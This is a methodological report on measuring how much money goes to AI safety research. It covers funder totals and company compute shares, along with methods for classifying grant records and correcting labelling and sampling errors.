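| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Planned giving on catastrophic risks, which go beyond AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An estimate, starting from $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising in June |
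| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that also covers its other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations, which may still change |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communications with Manifund |

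The amounts for all funders in the bulletin add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Giving has clearly grown, but these totals can't establish by how much. The 2025 total is mostly money already given, while the 2026 total includes money that is only hoped for, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

### Research inside companies

AI companies pay for safety research out of revenue and investment, and none of this spending appears in grant databases. The usual way to estimate it is to multiply the number of safety researchers by the yearly cost of each one, which has to include salary, benefits, offices and computing.

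An early calculation of this kind, from 2023, covered four companies. It assumed 5 to 20 safety researchers at DeepMind, 5 to 20 at OpenAI, 10 to 40 at Anthropic and 5 to 15 at Conjecture, a small start-up. It put the yearly cost per researcher between $300,000 and $600,000, depending on the company. The estimated total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

Most of that uncertainty was about the size of the teams, but the estimate of cost per person was also weak. The calculation put an employee's full cost at about twice the salary, a rule based on the tax returns of two non-profits whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. Companies that train the largest models use far more computing than these non-profits did, so the rule probably understated the companies' costs even then.

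The method can still give a rough figure for staff. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, they would cost $180 million a year at $600,000 each, or $300 million at $1 million each. Both totals are illustrations and exclude computing, which would add a large amount.

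Figures on computing use now offer a second way to trace spending that government records leave out, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company divides its computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing used for AI research went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

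An analyst can convert the share into dollars by multiplying it by Anthropic's spending on research computing. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the filing that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $356 million in six months, which is more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2025 and over ten times the early annual estimate for all four companies.

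This estimate is rough because its two inputs don't quite match. The $5.93 billion includes employees' everyday use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, some of which may fall outside AI research. The 6 percent comes from a single week just after the six-month period. If the true average was 4 percent, the estimate drops to $237 million, and each percentage point changes it by $59 million. The estimate also excludes salaries. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports the company's caution that some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

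Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them more reliable. Its draft prospectus gave no amount for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Other companies may divide their computing differently, so applying Anthropic's 6 percent to the whole industry would be little better than guessing.

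Published papers offer another possible measure. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* uses them to calculate the safety share of companies' research, but warns that this share may not reflect what the companies devote to safety. A company can keep its most important work secret, or publish safety papers more readily than papers that would help its competitors.

### Errors that shrink or inflate private money

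Private giving looks smaller than it is when donors don't have to report it. Some wealthy donors give through limited liability companies or donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that another organisation manages. Inside Philanthropy points out that outsiders can't tell whether these donors' grant databases are complete, even when the databases are well designed and easy to search.

Funders that publish their grants can also leave gaps. EA Funds' database of public grants gives each one's recipient, amount and project summary. For its Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many individual AI safety researchers, the database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million. EA Funds' own payout chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million, so about 14 percent of the money is missing from the database. The two sources agree exactly for 2025, so the gap lies in other years and could distort a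 trend based on the database.

Grant records can also obscure support given as an investment. When Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. An analyst could therefore find the donation in the records and miss the AI investment behind it.

Overcounting comes mainly from announcements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund first recommended $64.58 million in its main 2026 round, then lowered the total to $63.13 million and publicly withdrew one recommendation. That change was small, but funding plans can also fail completely. The FTX Future Fund promised large grants in 2022, months before the company behind it went bankrupt, and recipients had to return some of the money. Its archived grant list is one of Trace's sources, so anyone using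 those entries should check how much the recipients kept.

Donated computing can also inflate the figures. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The full sum is far larger than most grants, and entering it all under 2026 would overstate that year's funding. It averages $50 million a year, at Nvidia's own prices.

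Recipients' accounts can help catch both kinds of error. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the commitments that one research non-profit received in 2025 and names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. An analyst can look for matching entries in those funders' grant lists. A shortfall would point to missing grants or to money from other funders. The $30 million should stay out of the total because much of it is already counted under the funders' names.

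## Deciding which records count as AI safety, and measuring the error

Government grant databases have no public label for AI safety, so an analyst has to sort awards by their titles and abstracts. The four main methods are searching for keywords, training a classifier on labelled examples, grouping papers that cite one another, and giving a language model a written definition. Every method misses some safety work and includes some unrelated work. Because AI safety is a small part of research, wrongly flagging 2 percent of other awards can nearly double the total.

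### Keyword lists and trained classifiers

A keyword search needs a list of terms and a rule for how many of them must appear in a record. The OECD's Fundstat project used this method to find AI research in general, not AI safety, in 13 funding databases. Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, began with two existing lists of AI terms. They then looked for more candidates in AI journals, using software that represents each word as a series of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. After removing the most ambiguous candidates, they repeated the search on the funders' own project descriptions.

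The last step was to divide the terms into core and non-core. A project counted as AI-related if its abstract contained one core term, such as "machine learning", or two non-core terms, such as "neural network", which can also refer to a brain.

By this measure, AI funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Some databases didn't cover the whole period, so the OECD also gives a total for the nine funders with continuous data, which rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. The two totals cover different periods but grew at similar average rates, about 17 and 15 percent a year, so gaps in coverage probably explain little of the increase.

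Anyone can inspect a keyword list and repeat the search, and funders with confidential records can run the OECD's code themselves and share only the results. But while "machine learning" has few other meanings, the vocabulary of AI safety is full of ordinary words such as "alignment", "robustness" and "oversight". Analysts can add exclusions, but these prevent only the mistakes that somebody has thought of. PARIS21's *Identifying Funding towards Statistics*, which describes a method for tracking aid to official statistics, excludes projects that mention "land mine" because landmine surveys aren't statistical surveys.

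A trained classifier, such as NSF's internal tool for sorting proposals, learns from records that people have labelled, so it doesn't need a fixed list of terms. Because it uses the whole text, it can recognise a robustness project that contains none of the expected terms. Raising the cut-off for its scores removes irrelevant records but also loses more of the relevant ones.

The labels are the main expense, so some studies reuse existing ones. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) trained a cybersecurity classifier on subject tags that authors and editors had already attached to preprints. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025), a newer Fundstat study, used researchers' own judgements of whether their work served the UN's development goals. Researchers may overstate the social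 value of their own projects, and a classifier trained on their answers would reproduce that bias. The main research repositories have no tag for AI safety, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) had staff label papers for its safety classifier.

### Citation clusters

Researchers usually cite earlier work on the same problem, so papers in a cluster linked by many citations tend to share a subject even when their vocabulary differs. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used CSET's map of such clusters to look for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

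The researchers took their keywords from three overviews of AI safety and left out terms that are common throughout machine learning, such as "distributional shift". They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

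| Area | Clusters | Papers | Share judged relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79 to 96 percent |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79 to 86 percent |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62 to 81 percent |

The 5 percent threshold makes the method useful because a cluster could qualify when only one paper in 20 used the expected words, and the citations would bring in the others. The hand check shows how much irrelevant work came with them. Multiplying each cluster's size by its relevant share and adding the results gives about 12,700 safety papers. The reward-learning part of that total is uncertain because the study reports one cluster's relevant share as 81 percent in the main text and 56 percent in the appendix. Using the appendix's figures lowers the number of relevant reward-learning papers from about 2,900 to 2,550.

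Toner and Acharya warn that plenty of relevant papers probably lie outside the eight clusters. They discarded five shortlisted clusters on interpretability, which by their estimates contained about 530 relevant papers. The study therefore found at most about 89 percent of interpretability papers, and less if clusters that never reached the shortlist contained others. Another cluster, which included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out much of the field's technical agenda, failed the test because fewer than half of the cluster's papers were about AI.

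The map's AI clusters held more than 1.9 million papers, so Toner and Acharya suggest that safety may be less than 1 percent of AI research. That conclusion is fairly reliable for the three areas they studied, because even if they had found only two thirds of the relevant papers, the share would be about 1 percent.

Clusters are less useful for studying funding because grant abstracts rarely cite anything. They also make trends hard to update. CSET revised its map before the study came out, so the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Anyone repeating the work has to use the closest matches in the new map.

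### Language models with a written definition

A language model can apply a definition written in ordinary English, without a large set of training labels. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used a small OpenAI model to classify 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal 2025 by their titles, abstracts and subject terms. The model's instructions were to count a project only if AI played a substantive part, and to ignore routine statistics and computing. It labelled 9,363 projects (15.9 percent) as AI.

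Written instructions can draw distinctions that keywords can't. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, instructed a model to accept a conference paper only if its main subject was AI safety or AI ethics. They gave the model examples in the instructions. A method for making language models produce less harmful text counted as safety, but protection against ordinary cyberattacks did not.

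The model screened only papers that had already matched a keyword. The keyword search reduced 102,329 papers to 11,831, and the model cut those to 6,442. This takes much less computation than running the model on every paper, but the model can't recover papers that the keyword search missed. In a test, the safety keywords found 68 of 75 known safety papers, which suggests that the two steps together can find at most about 91 percent of safety papers.

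A model that does well on one subject may do worse on another. Aiken and colleagues used the same Google model and a similar procedure to find papers on two subjects. In their tests, it found every relevant paper on developing language models but only 73 percent of those on chip design and fabrication. Good results for AI research as a whole are therefore weak evidence that a model can identify AI safety papers.

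### Why small errors matter in a small field

Analysts describe a classifier's errors with three measures. Recall is the fraction of relevant records that it finds. Precision is the fraction of its flagged records that are relevant. Specificity is the fraction of irrelevant records that it leaves out.

Suppose a database contains 10,000 awards, of which 200 are about AI safety. A classifier finds 90 percent of the safety awards (its recall) and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, so its specificity is 98 percent.

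| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety awards | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other awards | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 376 | 9,624 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 376 awards as AI safety, or 3.8 percent of the database, when the true share is 2 percent. Only 180 of the 376 are safety awards, a precision of 48 percent. The classifier still labels 97.8 percent of all awards correctly, but a rule that flagged nothing would score 98 percent, so overall accuracy is a poor measure for a rare category.

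Precision is low because there are 49 other awards for every safety award. The general formula, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives in medical terms, is:

precision = (recall × true share) / [recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)]

If safety made up 20 percent of the awards, the same classifier would have a precision of 92 percent.

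Missed awards and false alarms can also cancel out. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) notes that, for given error rates, a raw count is correct on average only when the true share has one particular value. For this classifier that value is 16.7 percent, close to the 15.9 percent that Nananukul and Kejriwal report for AI at NIH. A classifier with these error rates could therefore measure NIH's AI share almost perfectly but put a true safety share of 2 percent in the same database at nearly 4 percent.

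If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct the total. The reported share consists of the safety awards that the classifier finds plus its false alarms:

reported share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0176/0.88 = 0.02, the correct 2 percent.

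In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that it fails if the test is equally likely to flag relevant and irrelevant cases, since the denominator is then zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same formula when a language model does the labelling. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviews studies that classified text by machine and finds that researchers almost never corrected for misclassification or even discussed it.

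The formula corrects the number of safety awards but can't identify the 196 false alarms, so publishing the flagged list as a list of safety grants would be misleading. It also doesn't correct the dollar total. If the false alarms include several large AI centres, the error in dollars could be proportionally much bigger than the error in the number of awards.

### Measuring the error by hand

Somebody has to read and label a sample of awards to estimate the error rates. A simple random sample is inefficient, since a sample of 500 from the 10,000 awards would include only about 10 on safety. Sampling the flagged and unflagged awards separately is better.

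Suppose the analyst reads 200 of the 376 flagged awards and finds that 96, or 48 percent, are about safety. This implies that about 180 of all the flagged awards are about safety. The analyst then reads 1,000 of the 9,624 unflagged awards and finds 2 on safety, which implies that the classifier missed about 19. Recall is therefore about 180/199, or 90 percent. The remaining 196 flagged awards are false alarms, which gives a specificity of 98 percent.

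The estimate of recall depends heavily on those 2 awards. The sample could by chance have contained none, which would put recall at 100 percent, or 5, which would put it at 79 percent. Reading more unflagged awards improves the estimate, especially those just below the classifier's cut-off, as long as the analyst allows for having sampled them more heavily. Pooling the two samples without adjusting for their different sampling rates would give a recall of 98 percent, because the classifier flagged 96 of the 98 safety awards that the analyst found. That figure is far too high, since the analyst read more than half of the flagged awards and only about a tenth of the others.

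Error rates also have to be measured on records like the ones under study. In Roytburg and Miller's test, the safety keywords matched 41.3 percent of papers that weren't about safety. But when they searched all the papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, only 12.8 percent matched any safety or ethics keyword. Putting these figures into the correction formula gives a safety share of minus 58 percent. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like this means the error rates don't fit the data. The test probably included many ethics papers, which share much of their vocabulary with safety papers and are far rarer at NeurIPS than in the test.

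Labels made by hand contain errors too, so two people should label the same awards independently. The simplest check is raw agreement, the fraction of awards to which they give the same label. For a rare category this is almost always high, because both people reject nearly everything. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

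A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people read 1,000 awards and each marks 20 as safety, but only 5 awards are marked by both. They agree on 970 awards, or 97 percent. Chance alone would give 96.1 percent, so kappa is only 0.23, and their labels are a poor basis for measurement.

Published kappas sometimes need checking. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two people, but that figure is the raw agreement rate, since they agreed on 111 of 120 papers. If each person accepted about half of the papers, the kappa would be 0.85, still high. Even a perfect kappa shows only that two people apply a definition in the same way, because they can share the same misunderstanding.

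### Error rates that change over time

Labelling a new sample every year is expensive, so analysts would like to measure the errors once and reuse the result. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) shows that recall and specificity can be reused this way but precision can't, because it changes whenever the true share of relevant records changes.

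Suppose safety awards double from 200 to 400 out of 10,000, while the classifier's recall and specificity stay the same. It now flags 552 awards, 360 on safety and 192 on other topics, which is 47 percent more than before. An analyst who reuses the first year's precision and its fraction of safety awards among unflagged records would estimate about 284 safety awards, an increase of only 42 percent. The formula with recall and specificity gives the correct total of 400.

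That formula gives false results if recall or specificity changes. Suppose the true number stays at 200, but "trustworthy" becomes a fashionable word in AI abstracts and the classifier starts to flag 3 percent of other awards instead of 2. It now reports 474 awards, a false increase of 26 percent. Correcting both years with the old error rates raises the false increase to 56 percent, because the safety share then appears to rise from 2 to 3.1 percent.

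Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case of the same problem. A language model graded two other models' answers to exam questions, and Fiedler corrected both results using the same error rates. On the biology questions, the grader was much better at judging one model's answers than the other's, so the corrected comparison identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. Labeling can likewise be more accurate for one year's grant records than for another's.

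Recall can fall when researchers adopt new terms, or when applicants avoid words that politicians search for. Error rates can also change if a company updates its language model between one year's analysis and the next. The analyst can easily fix this last problem by classifying all the years again with one version of the model. For the others, the analyst needs a hand-labelled sample from each period, ideally read by people who can't see the dates. If that costs too much, labelling samples from the first and last years will at least show whether the error rates have changed.

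### Borderline cases

Labellers can be consistent only if the definition specifies how to treat borderline work, and a single decision about such work can greatly change the results. Toner and Acharya were unsure whether to count research on robots that learn by imitating people as reward learning, and decided to include it. Most papers in their largest reward-learning cluster were about such robots. If they had excluded this research, the cluster would probably have fallen below the 40 percent threshold, removing more than half of all the reward-learning papers.

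Definitions of AI safety range from broad to narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) centres on catastrophes that would permanently curtail humanity's potential. ETO counts research on making AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects in real use. ETO also requires safety to be a paper's main subject, and its labellers reject papers whose subject is unclear. Rejecting unclear papers improves precision but lowers recall somewhat.

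Robustness research often concerns narrow models, such as one that reads X-rays. ETO includes this research but generally leaves out work that only makes models more accurate. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) excludes safety papers about a single application, such as AI for electrical grids. A project testing whether an X-ray model still works with a new hospital's scanners would therefore probably count under ETO's criteria but not under that paper's. This difference matters a lot for grants, since many public funders support AI for particular uses.

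Explainability is on ETO's list, but the word also appears in abstracts where researchers promise an "explainable" medical tool and write little about how to explain it. The rule that safety must be the main subject would exclude most of these. Toner and Acharya also left out a cluster that was largely about data visualisation, even though they judged 28 percent of it relevant to interpretability.

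ETO excludes most privacy research, and Roytburg and Miller class data privacy as ethics. Projects that test whether a chatbot reveals personal information from its training data are harder to classify. Such a leak is unintended behaviour by the system itself, which is a good argument for counting these projects even under a definition that excludes other privacy work.

Hallucination, in which a language model presents false information as fact, doesn't appear in ETO's lists. One labeller could include it as a failure to do the intended job, while another could exclude it as a matter of general accuracy. A workable rule would count projects that study why models make confident errors, detect those errors or teach models to express doubt, and exclude projects that only try to raise scores on factual questions.

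The decision whether to count research on bias affects the most papers. ETO includes work on unwanted bias, because the designers of a credit-scoring system don't intend it to discriminate illegally, but excludes theoretical arguments about what fairness means. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put papers from the main fairness conferences in a separate ethics collection. Of Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, which cover bias as well as subjects such as privacy and misinformation. Adding all of these to the 3,483 papers that matched at least one safety keyword would increase the count by 85 percent.

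## Estimating a safety share from a sample of awards

An analyst can estimate the safety share by reading a random sample of awards instead of classifying every one. The Federation of American Scientists did this for awards that NSF's computing directorate made in fiscal 2018 to 2022. The method is easy to repeat, but the Federation's samples were too small to support some of its conclusions about trends.

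### The Federation's method and results

The Federation began with NSF's online award search, limited to the computing directorate. It used nine terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "reinforcement learning" and the abbreviations AI, ML, NLP and RL. The search returned about 1,000 awards for each fiscal year. Many had little to do with AI, because the Federation preferred to remove irrelevant awards later rather than miss relevant ones. The search terms omit "deep learning" and "neural network", but most abstracts with those words probably mention machine learning too.

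Next, the Federation gave each award a random number and kept the 100 lowest-numbered awards from each year. It then read the titles and abstracts of all 500 and sorted the awards by main aim into six AI categories and "other". It also assigned some awards a second or third aim.

| Category | What it covers | Share of AI money |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Reliability under attack or in unfamiliar conditions | About 6% |
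| Interpretability | Understanding how models reach their decisions | About 2% |
| Fairness | Reducing harmful bias in models | About 2% |
| Privacy | Training and using models without exposing personal data | Rising from under 1% to 5 or 6% |
| Capabilities | Making AI more competent, including shared resources such as computing clusters | 85 to 90%, together with applications |
| Applications | Using existing AI methods in other fields | Included in the line above |
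| Other | Research that is not about AI | Excluded |

The first four categories make up trustworthy AI. Together they received roughly 10 to 15 percent of the directorate's AI money each year, with no clear trend. Over the whole period, about 18 percent went to projects with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI, such as a project that mainly aims for better performance but would also make the model easier to interpret. That figure counts the full value of such projects, so it overstates the money spent on trustworthy AI.

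The Federation gives two versions of the increase in privacy funding. In the study's summary, the share rises from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, which implies fiftyfold growth. In the body, it rises from under 1 percent in 2018 to over 6 percent in 2022, which could mean little more than sixfold growth. The percentages are safer to cite than the multiple, which depends almost entirely on a tiny starting figure.

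### How precise a sample of 100 can be

A different random 100 awards would have given different shares. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. The simplest formula, for a share p in a sample of n awards, is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

This works badly for rare categories. For 2 awards in 100 it gives a range from −0.7 to 4.7 percent, and a share can't be negative. Wilson's formula avoids the problem:

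[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 6 awards in 100, Wilson's interval runs from 2.8 to 12.5 percent. For 2 in 100, it runs from 0.6 to 7 percent, so the true share for interpretability in a given year could be less than a third of the estimate or more than three times as large.

Even these intervals are too narrow for the Federation's figures, because they assume that all 100 awards are about AI. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports about 500 new AI projects across NSF in fiscal 2023. If the number was similar in earlier years, at least half of the 1,000 awards the search returned each year were probably not about AI by NSF's count. NSF may define AI more narrowly than the Federation did, so this is only a rough check. The Federation published its sorted sample, so an analyst can count the awards marked "other"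 directly.

The intervals also treat every award equally, while the Federation reports shares of money. When amounts differ, a few large awards can dominate the result, and the sample is worth less than its size suggests. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the amounts)² / (sum of the squared amounts)

If all awards are for the same amount, the effective size is the number of awards. If the standard deviation of the amounts equals their average, it is half that number. The table shows Wilson intervals for 100 AI awards, for 50, and for 50 whose unequal amounts reduce the effective size to 25. The last column is approximate because Wilson's formula was designed for counts.

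| Estimated share | 100 AI awards of equal size | 50 AI awards of equal size | 50 AI awards of unequal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 to 7.0% | 0.4 to 10.5% | 0.2 to 16.6% |
| 6% | 2.8 to 12.5% | 2.1 to 16.2% | 1.4 to 22.3% |
| 12% | 7.0 to 19.8% | 5.6 to 23.8% | 4.2 to 30.0% |

NSF's amounts may be more unequal than this. In 2023, for example, it funded an institute for trustworthy AI with $20 million, according to George Washington University's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023). Suppose a sample has 49 AI awards of $500,000 each, and only the three on robustness count as trustworthy AI. Trustworthy AI then accounts for 6.1 percent of the money. Adding a $20 million institute would lower that share to 3.4 percent if the institute studied AI in farming, or raise it to 48 percent if it studied trustworthy AI. Any one award has only a one in ten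 chance of entering a sample of 100 from 1,000, so the result could depend heavily on luck.

The Federation chose 100 awards a year because that number was manageable and it didn't expect a sample of 20 or 30 percent to give very different results from one of 10 percent. But precision depends mainly on the number of awards in the sample, and much less on the fraction of the total sampled. Reading 300 AI awards a year would have narrowed the interval for a 6 percent share to about 4 to 9 percent.

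### Which conclusions survive

The best-supported finding is that trustworthy AI received a fairly small share of the directorate's AI money. Pooling all five years gives a much larger sample. If that sample contained 250 AI awards and had an effective size of 125, an overall share of 12 percent would have an interval of about 7 to 19 percent. The exact share is uncertain, but most of the money clearly went to capabilities and applications, at least as the Federation sorted the awards.

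Robustness probably received more funding than interpretability over the five years. Among 250 awards of equal size, shares of 6 and 2 percent would mean 15 robustness awards and 5 interpretability awards. If the two subjects were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time. The awards differ in size, which weakens the evidence somewhat. No single year's sample is large enough to rank the subfields, so the sample can't establish that privacy overtook robustness in 2022.

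The evidence for a stable overall share is weak. If the true share had doubled from 10 percent in 2018 to 20 percent in 2022, a standard test comparing 100 AI awards from each of those years would have detected the increase only about half the time. With 50 AI awards from each year, it would have done so about 30 percent of the time. The Federation's samples could therefore easily have missed dramatic shifts, although it concludes that there were none.

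The yearly estimates also vary less than expected. If the true share had been 12 percent throughout, five random samples of 100 would typically produce estimates spanning about 7 percentage points. The reported estimates mostly fall within 5 points of each other. Chance sometimes produces results this close, so they aren't suspicious, but with this much sampling error, the flat line is poor evidence that NSF ignored the growing emphasis on trustworthy AI in national strategies.

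The increase in privacy funding is more plausible but still unproven. Suppose the samples had 1 privacy award in 2018 and 6 in 2022, each out of 100 AI awards. Even with no real change, a gap at least this large would appear about 12 percent of the time. The Federation also examined four subfields, which made it more likely that at least one would show a trend by chance.

Combining years would help, because the increase seems to have begun around 2020. If privacy had 2 awards out of 200 in the first two years and 15 out of 300 in the next three, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2 percent of the time. But that calculation overstates the evidence if the analyst chose 2020 as the dividing line after seeing the results. A fairer test would use a new sample from the roughly 900 unread awards in each of the same years.

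### Reading all the large awards

An analyst can get a much more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by treating large and small awards differently. Suppose a directorate makes 480 AI awards of $500,000 each and 20 of $6 million each, for a total of $360 million. Safety accounts for 48 of the small awards and 2 of the large ones, so it receives $36 million, or 10 percent.

A simple random sample of 100 awards would miss both of the large safety awards 64 percent of the time. In those samples, the estimated safety share would average about 7 percent. Over all possible samples, the margin of error is roughly 9.5 percentage points either way, almost as large as the true share.

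The better design is to read all 20 large awards and a random 80 of the 480 small ones. Each sampled small award then represents six. If 8 of the 80 are about safety, the estimate for small awards is 8 × 6 × $500,000 = $24 million. The two large safety awards add $12 million without scaling, which gives the correct total of $36 million. The margin of error falls to about 4 points, although the analyst still reads only 100 abstracts.

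Real awards come in many sizes, so an analyst would usually divide them into several groups by amount. Another option is to make each award's chance of selection proportional to its amount. If the analyst were selecting 100 awards from a set totaling $360 million, any award of $3.6 million or more would have a calculated chance of at least 100 percent, so the analyst would include it automatically.

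*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) used a design of this kind to estimate how much private grant money to US universities was for research. The data came from tax returns, where many grants share the same short description. The description "Education" alone covered $13.9 billion of the $126.4 billion, so misclassifying it would affect the estimate more than thousands of mistakes about small grants. The design therefore included the largest descriptions automatically and sampled from the rest with probabilities based on their dollar value.

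When the question is about the number of projects, an analyst who oversamples large awards must weight each sampled award properly, and the estimate may be less precise than one from a simple random sample. A study that reports both projects and money should calculate a separate interval for each.

### Using two independent readers

A bigger sample reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of one reader's habits. The Federation describes many of its decisions as judgement calls, and another reader might have made them differently. For instance, whether an award is classed as capabilities or robustness can depend on which of two stated goals the reader considers more important.

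People disagree even about broader distinctions. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), five trained people labelled abstracts from many disciplines and agreed only 75.4 percent of the time on whether a research method was AI. Detailed categories are even harder to agree on. For *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people agreed on 65.9 percent of software-engineering papers when sorting them into 22 research problems, and on 86.4 percent when sorting the same papers into three general types of research.

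In Koomullil's study, three people labeled the same sample of 651 grant descriptions as research or not research, and all three agreed on 77 percent of them. The estimated total for research differed by up to $3.93 billion depending on whose labels were used, which is 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. The readers then discussed the 152 descriptions on which they had disagreed, and their joint decisions put the total at $13.49 billion, $2.20 billion more than the first reader's labels alone.

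In a safety study, the two people who label the awards independently should settle their disagreements together and publish their original labels alongside the final ones. If one person's labels give a safety share of 9 percent and the other's give 15 percent, readers need to know that, even if the sampling interval around the agreed figure is narrow.

### A full count by language model, checked by people

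A language model can now read every award cheaply, so the first round of classification doesn't need a sample. Nananukul and Kejriwal's count at the National Institutes of Health covered more than ten times as many projects as the Federation's search returned over five years. A full count also shows how a field's share of projects differs from its share of money. AI projects made up 15.9 percent of the total and received 13.4 percent more funding than others. If that second figure compares average funding per project, AI received about 17.6 percent of the money.

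The model's mistakes still need correcting. As *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains, estimates from a small hand-labelled sample are unbiased but imprecise, while estimates from a model's labels are more precise but may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to combine the two. For a simple random sample, the basic estimate is:

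corrected share = model's share among all awards + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model labels 14 percent of 5,000 AI awards as trustworthy AI. Two people then label a random 500 of them and agree on a final label for each. They count 60 as trustworthy AI, or 12 percent, while the model counted 75 of the same 500, or 15 percent. The model's share was 3 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 awards is 14 + (12 − 15) = 11 percent.

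The gain in precision is larger when fewer of the model's labels differ from the people's. If the model wrongly included 20 of the 500 awards and missed 5, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the hand-labelled sample alone. The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues gives valid intervals even for a poor model, but they may then be no narrower than those from the hand-labelled sample.

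*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that expert labels for 5 to 10 percent of a collection are usually enough for such corrections. The Federation read about 10 percent of its search results, so by this rule its sample would be large enough to check a model. But for a rare subfield, the number of relevant awards in the sample is a better guide to whether it is large enough than the percentage of the collection it covers.

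A few mislabelled large centres can distort a dollar total, so the correction to that total has to account for award size. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) weights the model's error rates by views to handle a similar problem on online platforms, where some posts have far more views than others. For grants, the analyst should weight the errors by dollars.

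Koomullil tested a correction of this kind with a rule-based classifier and three language models, which labelled all 121,070 distinct grant descriptions. Before correction, eight ways of using their labels gave totals between $12.5 billion and $15.0 billion. After correction with the hand-labelled sample, all eight totals were within $0.4 billion of each other, and the choice of model affected the result far less than the choice of human reader for the sample.

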